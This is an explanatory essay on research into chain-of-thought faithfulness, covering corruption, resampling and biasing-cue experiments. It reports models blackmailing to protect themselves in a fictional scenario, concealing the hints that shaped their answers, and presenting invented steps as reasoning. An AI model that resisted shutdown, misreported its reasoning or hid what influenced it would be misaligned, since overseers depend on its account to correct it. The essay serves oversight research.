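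The safest cases are those where forced answering gives the same answer as a probe, which doesn't interrupt the model. R1 on MMLU comes closest, since both methods predicted its final answer well from the start. But when the two disagreed early in the reasoning, the forced answer matched the final answer more often. The probe may have missed some answers that were already present, or R1 may have worked them out only after the interruption, in which case it hadn't settled on an answer when the experimenters stopped it.

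## Does changing the reasoning change the answer?

Forced answering shows when an answer stops changing, but an answer that settles late may still owe nothing to what the text says. To find out whether a verdict depends on the written reasons, researchers change the reasons and see whether the verdict changes too. They have five main ways of doing this, and most of the results have more than one explanation:

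| Change to the reasoning | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete some or all of it | The text helped, through its content or through the extra computation | The model can reach the answer without it |
| Insert a mistake | The answer depends on what the text says | The model ignored the text, or noticed the mistake |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | The content mattered | The extra computation was enough, or the model needed neither |
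| Paraphrase it | The exact wording mattered | The meaning mattered, or the text had no effect |
| Resample from a chosen sentence | The answer depends on what the model wrote at that point | Other sentences would have led to the same answer |

### Early tests on a chat assistant

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried everything in the table except resampling. Their model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, not a reasoning model, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. It answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

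To insert a mistake, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning incorrectly, and the assistant continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The rewritten sentence changed the 24% to 20%, so the assistant calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, although the correct answer was slightly closer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the calculation.

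For each task, they plotted how often the altered chains gave the original answer and measured the area over the curve. If every shortened chain already gave the original answer, this area would be 0.

| Task | Area, shortened chains | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
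| MMLU (mixed exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions. Answers on LogiQA depended on the reasoning more than those on any other task except algebra, but accuracy hardly rose, so the reasoning must have led the model away from right answers nearly as often as towards them.

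Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the model's choice of words didn't carry hidden, useful information. Model size made more difference. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter version more often than that of the largest version. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can more often predict the answer directly, so it relies less on the written reasoning.

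### Does the text help by what it says?

Deleting the reasoning removes both its content and the forward passes the model would have run while writing it. To separate the two, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any task. But real reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points on every task except algebra, so only algebra offered much room for a gain. The researchers also point out that long strings of dots may be unlike anything in the model's training.

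*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the chain of thought with a single set of three dots, as Cox and colleagues did, and scores it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This removes both the content of the reasoning and the computation its tokens allow, so when an answer changes, the test can't show which of them mattered.

Some problems require a model to write out tokens before it answers. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. Each swap is easy to follow, but the ball's final position depends on all of them in order, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of writing tokens first depends on how many the model writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's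 length, the benefit is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, then under mild assumptions about the architecture the model can recognise every regular language. This means it can answer any yes/no question that a machine with a fixed number of states could answer by reading the input one symbol at a time, such as whether the ball ends up under the first cup. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, a model that answers immediately can't do this for inputs of every length. With polynomially many tokens, models can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

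So if the list of swaps is long enough, the model can only guess the answer before it writes out its reasoning. These theorems are about what a model with suitable weights could do on arbitrarily long inputs. They don't show that any particular exam question is too hard for one forward pass, or that a trained model uses its text as the proofs describe.

The text can also help without consisting of readable reasons. When a model tracks a ball under swapped cups, writing "third cup" after a swap helps because the next pass can start from it. A row of dots can't record where the ball is, but it does give the model more passes. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman as finding that longer outputs may help partly through the added computation and not only through the written steps. If the added computation is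 the whole explanation, deleting the text would change the answer, but the answer would fail the content test.

### A closing line that gives the answer

Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026) showed in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this sentence can distort any test that corrupts a solution and measures how much accuracy drops.

Garcia took correct solutions to grade-school word problems and divided each into thirds. He corrupted every step in one third by swapping operations and adding one to numbers, then gave Qwen 2.5-3B the question with the damaged solution and asked for the answer. He also ran the test with only the closing answer line removed. These were the accuracies:

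| What the model received | With the closing answer line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact solution | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Errors in the first third | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Errors in the middle third | 0.970 | 0.897 |
| Errors in the last third | 0.210 | 0.920 |
| Question only | 0.060 | 0.060 |

With the answer line in place, the last third seems to do all the work. Without it, the same corruption costs four points instead of 76. Adding one to every number turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25", and the model copies it. (The paper attributes the fall from 0.970 to 0.210 to 100 problems in one place and 300 in another. The results without the line come from 300.)

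The right-hand column also shows that the solution as a whole matters a great deal, since the model solves only 6% of the problems without one. Yet errors in any single third of the solution lower accuracy by at most about six points, so the model must make up for most of the damage using the other two thirds.

Sixty synthetic problems whose solutions never restate the answer gave the opposite pattern. Corrupting the first third of the solution cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 0.800 to 0.033, while corrupting the last third only cut it to 0.700. These solutions define their quantities at the start, and the later steps depend on them.

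Garcia then combined correct and wrong steps with correct and wrong closing lines:

| Steps | Closing answer | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

His conclusion that the closing answer matters far more than the steps holds when the closing answer is correct, since wrong steps then lower accuracy by five points at most. But when the closing answer is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one.

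Further tests used reasoning with correct steps but a wrong answer at the end. Qwen 2.5-3B gave that wrong answer 63% of the time, three models with about 7 billion parameters did so 98% to 100% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Garcia used a more emphatic wrong ending for some of the smaller models. With the same ending throughout, the rates for Qwen 2.5 were 59% at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since Qwen3-14B copied the wrong answer 48% of the time.

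The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. Whether the model had written the solution itself made little difference. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong ending to its own solutions 69% of the time.

These results don't show that the models decide before they reason. Garcia also had the 3 and 7 billion parameter Qwen 2.5 models write their own solutions to 200 problems and forced an answer after each step. Of the problems each model eventually solved, the smaller model gave the right answer after the first step on 3.5% and the larger on 4.1%. The smaller model's overall accuracy was 2% after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end. This test can't detect wrong answers that a model settled on early, but the gradual rise in accuracy shows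 that most of the correct answers came from the written reasoning.

Garcia's results undermine earlier claims about where the important steps are, if the answer appeared near the end of the reasoning in those studies. He ran a corruption test like that of Lanham and colleagues and found that the final steps no longer seemed to matter most once he removed the answer line. Their own mistake test is less vulnerable to this problem than his version because their model wrote a new ending after each mistake. Their test with shortened chains is more vulnerable because cutting the last sentence often removed the answer too. The test that corrupted numbers around the commitment boundary has a similar weakness if the later text repeats the answer. Garcia recommends testing with the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the reasoning, and corrupting each part in turn.

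Copying a stated conclusion isn't a failure to deliberate. A person who has written "the answer is 24" under her working will normally report 24 without redoing the sum. If someone secretly changes the 24 to 25, her report shows how she copies but very little about how she reached 24.

### Which steps carry the answer?

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by removing every step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it. They tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. From each chain, they took the shortest opening stretch that led to the right answer, then deleted steps one at a time as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts.

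On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough. Removing steps in random order still left only 22% to 33% of them, so many different small selections may work equally well. A step the model can do without may still have influenced the answer in the original run.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether single steps influence the answer in a more controlled setting. Their prompts list facts about made-up names. A prompt might say that Dax's teacher is Grunkum and Grunkum's neighbour is Tolva, then ask for the neighbour of Dax's teacher. The model writes each name along the way as a numbered step. In some runs, the researchers replaced "Grunkum" in the written step with another name. In others, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that name with ones from a run where the model had written the other name. They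 counted only switches to the answer that followed from the new name.

Editing the text of Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched its answer in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the activations did so in 76.9%. Putting the same activations at a random position had an effect in only 11.3%. Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, especially in longer problems. The effect of replacing its activations fell from 68% on problems with two steps to 30% on problems with six.

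Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter. But part of the gap may come from their other method, which replaced activations at only one layer and left the original name readable in the layers below. Even their upper bound, the same kind of replacement at the underlying fact in the prompt, switched only 83% of answers, fewer than text editing did. Editing the text also tests more directly whether different reasons would have led to a different verdict.

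By that standard Qwen3-4B does very well, since its answer followed the content of the edited step. But that step contradicted a fact still in the prompt, and the model usually continued from the wrong name instead of going back to the list and correcting it, as a careful reader would have.

### When ignoring a mistake is good judgement

A model that keeps its answer after someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read it carefully and corrected the mistake. A bookkeeper who finds that someone has changed a 5 to a 6 in her ledger will correct it and reach the same total, even though she relies on the figures. An arithmetic slip is no reason to believe a different answer, so the dependence test doesn't require the answer to change.

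Kang and colleagues examined what GPT-OSS-20B writes after such a mistake. The model added pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, and they changed a digit in one of the steps. In 60 continuations that they labelled by hand, the model did the following:

- It openly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of cases.
- It carried the mistake through to a wrong answer in 3.3%.
- It added an odd extra step that cancelled the mistake in 10.0%. For example, when a changed digit had it adding 500 to 252 instead of 100, it went on to subtract 325, which gave the correct sum of 427.
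- It reasoned with the mistake but gave the correct answer anyway in 13.3%.

Most of the continuations dealt with the mistake explicitly, but almost none of the final answers changed, so an experimenter who recorded only the answers might have concluded that the text had no effect. Kang and colleagues caution that even an open correction could be a rationalization, if the model already had the right sum and noticed only that the text was leading to a different one. The last two kinds of response look much more like defenses of an answer the model already had.

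They also measured how often the next number followed from the changed digit, and the average was 39.3%. When they changed the final sum just before the model had to copy it, the model still wrote the original sum about half the time. They infer that in those cases the model had determined the answer independently of its chain of thought. That inference is too strong, because the two numbers that add up to the sum were still in the text, and the model could have added them again.

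An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that inserting a mistake into a step makes the model rely less on that step. Attention controls how much a model draws on each earlier position. The researchers recorded attention patterns from undisturbed problems and imposed them on runs with a changed digit. The model then followed the changed digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it set its own attention. Imposing patterns from other runs with changed digits gave 14.7%, so imposing a pattern doesn't by itself explain the increase. If the model does draw less on a digit that doesn't fit, corrupting a step can make it look less important than it normally is. The evidence comes mainly from one step in easy sums, and harder reasoning may be different.

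### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids inserted mistakes altogether. The experimenter cuts the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and lets the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will begin with a sentence that means something different, and their answers show what would have happened without the original one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define a sentence's importance as

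$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the model continues from the original sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it writes a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning instead. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. If the right answer comes up in 80% of runs with $S_i$ and 50% of runs with $T_i$, and every other run gives the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.22.

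They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using 20 chains of thought on ten hard mathematics problems. Forced answering had made calculations look most important, but with resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Once a sentence proposes converting the number to binary and counting the digits, the calculation that follows is almost automatic. Forced answering would make the calculation look important because the answer only appears there, while resampling would make the proposal look important.

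This is good evidence that the content matters, because the alternative sentences differ in meaning but leave the model as much room to compute. However, the researchers chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so the outcome was uncertain from the start. Twenty chains are also too few to show how often a model's reasoning depends on its plans in this way.

A model may repeat a removed idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. They started from chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually stayed out after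 one to four resampling attempts, and removing them hardly affected the outcome. Their measured importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points from an even split between two outcomes. Removing sentences that laid out the blackmail plan had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts, ethical considerations or alternative options. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often the models went on to blackmail. The researchers also resampled from the same point until the model itself produced a sentence expressing the same kind of thought. These resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The two kinds of sentence differed less in their immediate effects: 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the resampled ones shifted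 the plan in the text around them. The models seem to have returned to their original plan more often after a handwritten sentence.

A model computes its activations from the text, so a resampled sentence would have had the same effect if a researcher had typed it. The resampled sentences must have worked better because they fit the situation and the preceding argument better, not because the model "meant" them. People, too, can dismiss a general remark about ethics more easily than an objection to the plan they have just made. When the model's own text included such an objection, the decision to blackmail often changed, whereas removing its stated concern for survival made almost no difference.

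## What do unmentioned biasing cues show about how the answer was reached?

Editing a chain of thought can show whether the answer depends on the text, but the answer may also depend on things the text never mentions. To find these influences, researchers change the prompt instead of the reasoning. They add a biasing cue, which shifts the answer without being a good reason for it, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue's effect. If it doesn't, the stated reasons may still have affected the answer. In the earlier greenhouse example, the model never mentioned the user's remark, yet it answered C because of what it wrote.

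### Counting admissions

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) had the model answer each question twice, once without a cue and once with a cue that pointed to a different option, such as a professor's opinion. They kept only the questions on which the model switched to the cued option. A second language model then read the reasoning from the cued run and judged whether it admitted the cue's influence. The admission rate is the share of these switches where the reasoning admitted the influence. It therefore excludes cases where the model openly considered the cue and rejected it.

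Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, switches to the cued option on 200 of them, and admits the cue's influence in 90. The raw admission rate is 45%. But models sometimes change their answers for no good reason. Chua and Evans found that this happened about 1% to 5% of the time through randomness or small changes in the prompt, while their cues made reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time. If the chance rate here is 3%, 30 answers would have changed anyway, and about a third of those would have landed on the cued option by luck. These 10 switches owe nothing to the cue, so an accurate text wouldn't blame it. With $m$ admissions, $s$ switches and $c$ switches expected by chance, the corrected rate is

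$$\frac{m}{s-c} = \frac{90}{200-10} \approx 47\%$$

The correction is small for a strong cue and large for a weak one. If a cue produced only 25 switches and six admissions, the rate would rise from 24% to 40%. Both calculations assume that the judge never finds an admission in a chance switch.

For one cue in *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) moved a wrong option to position A, and the models switched to it in only 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. At the top of Chua and Evans's range for chance switching, chance would account for about half of those switches.

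### Reasoning models admit more

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that established this method, by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin's group arranged the prompt so that the correct option always came in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

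Neither was a reasoning model. Chua and Evans asked whether reasoning training changes this, and compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones on seven kinds of cue. Their judge had a strict instruction: repeating the cue didn't count, and the text had to describe the cue's effect on the answer. These are the admission rates for five of the cues:

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
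|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours an option | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marks the right option in the examples and one option in the question | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

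The best-known figures from this study, 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, apply only to the professor cue. When a user expressed doubt, no model's chain of thought reliably included that doubt as the reason for the changed answer.

Long chains of thought include many things, so a reasoning model's might include the cue whether or not it affected the answer. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated a score that penalises claims of influence where there was none. The reasoning models still scored highest. On every cue except the last two in the table, they also beat a model that reports influence at random.

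In one example, the question asks which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, QwQ correctly chose the Mississippian. When told that a professor favoured the Hohokam, it wrote that the Mississippian seemed the best fit, then that it should "respect the professor's choice", and answered Hohokam. Here the cue affected the answer through the text, as one of the stated reasons. An expert's opinion is some evidence, so it wasn't a terrible reason. In a response that didn't admit the cue's influence, the model claimed that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

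The admission rate partly reflects how acceptable it is to cite a cue. Chua and Evans suspect that training makes it more acceptable for a model to cite a professor than to say that it gave in when questioned. To test whether training on human preferences could also encourage models to leave out a cue's influence, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which admitted that influence. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response without the admission in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which reasoning model had written them. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers use. A reward based only on the final answer, like the main one used to train DeepSeek-R1, would have been the same for both responses.

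According to Young, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into prompts in a 2025 study and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint's influence only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint but not reporting it. The models learned to use the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### The judge matters as much as the model

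Young tested 12 reasoning models with openly available weights on 498 exam questions and adapted the six kinds of hint from Chen's group. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and together they produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. He had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. He also used a second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an admission. Where it found none, three other language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two methods gave these admission rates for the same texts:

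| Hint | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
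| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that apply social pressure, meaning the earlier-answer and professor hints. But under the second method, models acknowledge the professor hint more often than any other. Young also writes that the ranking of the models is stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one and seventh under the other.

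The large gap for the professor probably comes from the difference between mentioning a cue and relying on it. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me work it out", then argue for C independently. The phrase search would count that as an admission, but a judge looking for dependence would not. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) handled this better by separating texts that rely on the cue, mention but discard it, or never mention it. Claiming to discard a cue and then following it is arguably worse than not mentioning it, because the text then contains a false statement about the cue.

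The same problem affects Young's most striking figure. He searched separately for words connected with the hint in the chain of thought and in the final reply to the user. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies, which Young describes as systematic suppression. But a word search also counts passages that dismiss the hint, and the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply containing only a letter would also score zero. The result matters to users who see only the reply, because the admissions were nearly all in the reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model wrote the reply after the reasoning.

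Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Young found admissions in 74.8% of DeepSeek-R1's switches, almost twice the 39% that Chen's group reported. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of admission, and possible updates to the model. None of these factors concerns whether R1 decides for the reasons it gives.

### Biases that nobody planted

All these cues are sentences or marks that an experimenter added to the prompt. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for influences that arise in ordinary decisions. They had one language model read a sample of loan applications and suggest attributes that might affect the outcome, such as the applicant's gender or writing style. For each attribute, they generated two versions of many applications, meant to differ only in that attribute, and asked the tested model to approve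 or reject both. They called an attribute an unverbalized bias if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs with opposite outcomes.

They then compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built from the same base model. Reasoning training made almost no difference:

| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
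|---|---|---|
| Attributes with a significant effect | 107 | 99 |
| Of these, cited often enough to count as mentioned | 104 (97.2%) | 96 (97.0%) |
| Unverbalized biases | 3 | 3 |

Both models favoured minority applicants without saying so. QwQ also favoured women, while the ordinary model favoured formal writing.

This result is weaker than the matching percentages suggest. The attributes tested in the loan task included income, debt and collateral, which any loan officer would discuss, so the 97% may mostly show that both models write about finances. Under the 30% threshold, an ordinary model that cited an attribute in 35% of the relevant pairs and a reasoning model that cited it in 90% would also both count as mentioning it. With only three biases left in each model, the comparison could easily miss a moderate improvement.

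Chance is a bigger problem here than in the experiments with planted hints, because the biases are small. In one of the study's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite decisions on two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

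The study's significance test makes it possible to estimate how many of those flips religion caused. Let $b$ be the number of flips that favoured the minority applicant and $c$ the number that went the other way. An effect of 3.7 points means that $b - c$ is about 92. The test, known as McNemar's test, uses the statistic

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The reported p-value of about nine in ten million corresponds to a test statistic of about 24, which implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. If religion only ever helped minority applicants, about 260 of these flips might have happened by chance between any two runs, leaving about 92 that religion caused. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 flips. If all 43 were among those caused by religion, the true rate at which the reasoning admits religion's influence would be nearly 50% instead of 12%.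 The actual rate could be anywhere between the two. The pair of responses about debt can't prove that religion changed that decision either, since it may have been one of the chance flips.

Even so, there are good reasons to think that tests with planted hints overstate how often reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. A model that goes over the prompt at length will often come across a planted hint and can quote it, whereas a preference for minority applicants isn't written in the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that such biases lie deeper in what the model has learned and are harder to put into words. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar pattern with less obvious cues. Models trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged following a written hint, but they rarely mentioned the order of the options, and they acknowledged visual cues, such as a thicker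 outline around an object, less often than written ones.

However, models can write about such influences. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast cited race as a factor in 67.5% of its responses to unaltered applications, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which could be true or another false denial.

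### Silence and rationalization

Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint experiments that a chain of thought often serves as a post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the reasons it gives did not produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this, arguing that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete and still contain reasons that affected the answer. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it discloses every critical cause. By that standard, a chain of thought that omits a critical hint is unfaithful even if its stated reasons largely determined the answer. They also reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is a fair point about relying on chains of thought for safety, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons had no effect on the answer.

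The evidence for incompleteness comes from several tests on reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was black squares and the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings. The share reached 60% in one of the small models and 72% in tests on two larger ones, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. When tags in the prompt gave the answer, nearly all of the two larger models' answers stayed the same, except for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint therefore seems to matter more for some kinds of hint than for others.

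In another test, the researchers trained a model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without any reasoning. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the eligible texts contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it. But a text was eligible only if the model already gave the hinted answer without reasoning, so the model didn't need to write the step to reach that answer. The test may show that the model's stored knowledge of the step's content supported the answer, which is different from showing that the written step did.

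The researchers also sampled many responses to the same hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$, and they take the rise as a sign that the silent responses were merely incomplete. The numbers don't require that. If each response independently mentions the hint with probability $r$, the chance of at least one mention is

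$$1 - (1-r)^{k}$$

With $r = 0.134$ and $k = 16$, the chance of at least one mention is 90%. A model that left the cue out 87% of the time would therefore produce the same result, whatever role the texts without a mention played in reaching the answer. For the black squares and the tags, the small models' rate hardly rose with more attempts, as expected if they almost never mention such cues.

Their judge was also poor at spotting admissions. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the texts it marked as admissions were admissions, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and got the same overall results, so the judge's errors probably don't explain their findings.

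The most informative test separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer, C, with probability 0.05 when there is no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.20, the direct effect is 0.15. If the prompt has no hint but includes the reasoning the model wrote when it saw one, and the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the effect through the reasoning is 0.55.

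With the professor hint, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the text never mentioned the professor. It was larger than the direct effect in some cases but not others. The direct effect was generally larger for the tags, and the effect through the text was generally larger for the black squares. So a hint that a model doesn't mention can still influence its answer by changing what the model writes.

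However, the text can affect the answer even when the reasons in it don't. If the hinted reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", a model that reads it may just copy the answer, as the smaller models in Garcia's experiments often did. A text written to defend C would then have a large effect on the answer even if the model had chosen C before writing it.

### Three ways a cue can work

Suppose Ruth's sister remarks, just before Ruth writes her two pages, that she has never liked Daniel. Ruth decides to keep her keys and doesn't mention the remark. There are three ways it could have affected her:

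- *Hidden weight*: Ruth writes down fair reasons on both sides, and the remark counts as a further reason against Daniel when she decides.
- *Tilt*: The remark makes her dwell on the hospital and forget the loan, and she decides on what she has written.
- *Fixed answer*: The remark settles the matter, and she writes two pages to match.

If the remark had a hidden influence on Ruth's decision, her stated reasons still influenced it too, and Daniel might have won with a better record. Her account is true but incomplete, and it needs only a sentence about her sister.

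If the remark biased Ruth's reasoning, the step from the pages to the verdict is still sound. Her verdict depends on what the pages say, so it passes both the dependence test and the content test. The fault lies in how the reasons got onto the page, as it did for Roy, whose love for his daughter changed how he weighed the evidence about restaurants. Ruth could sincerely report her reasons without knowing that her sister had influenced them. Adding a sentence about the remark wouldn't fix the pages either, because they would still omit the loan.

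The claim that Ruth decided for the reasons she gave is false only if the remark fixed her answer. In that case, her answer was settled before she began to write, and she would have written pages supporting it whatever she remembered. The claim would then be false even if every sentence she wrote about Daniel were true.

Each possibility makes different predictions about a model. Suppose the original reasoning supports B and the cue points to C:

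| How the cue works | Add the cue, keep the original reasoning | Remove the cue, insert the cued reasoning without its stated answer | Add the cue, force an answer before any reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight | C becomes likelier, but strong reasons for B can still win | C becomes only slightly likelier | At most a lean towards C |
| Tilt | Little change | C becomes much likelier | At most a lean towards C |
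| Fixed answer | The model answers C | C may become likelier if the arguments are persuasive | The model answers C |

The middle experiment can't show whether the cue fixed the answer before the reasoning began or only made C more likely, since arguments written to defend C may well lead the model to C even if its answer wasn't yet fixed. Interrupting the model to force an answer helps distinguish the two, subject to the usual doubts about that method. A cue's effect can also vary from question to question, and an average over hundreds of questions would hide those differences.

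The results fit different rows for different cues. The answer key in tags looks most like a fixed answer, because its direct effect was generally larger than its effect through the text, and replacing the text rarely changed the larger models' answers. The black squares look more like a tilt, though some of their effect may come from copied answers. The professor seems to work both directly and through the text. The clearest case of a fixed answer, cited by Barez and colleagues, comes from work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Internally, it worked backwards from the hint to an invented intermediate value of 0.8, which it then presented as a step towards 4.

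Sometimes the text doesn't even support the cued answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues found many responses in which the model reasoned correctly and then gave a different answer without explanation, which they call inconsistent reasoning. In one, the model wrote that the door was closer to the camera than the refrigerator, then concluded that "the refrigerator is indeed closer". A similar conflict may explain why, for Qwen3-32B, the effect through the text was negative when the hint was an answer key in tags. The reasoning it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its original reasoning did, so the hint must have led it to that answer by another route. In these cases, the cue determined the answer despite the stated reasons, and readers can see the mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

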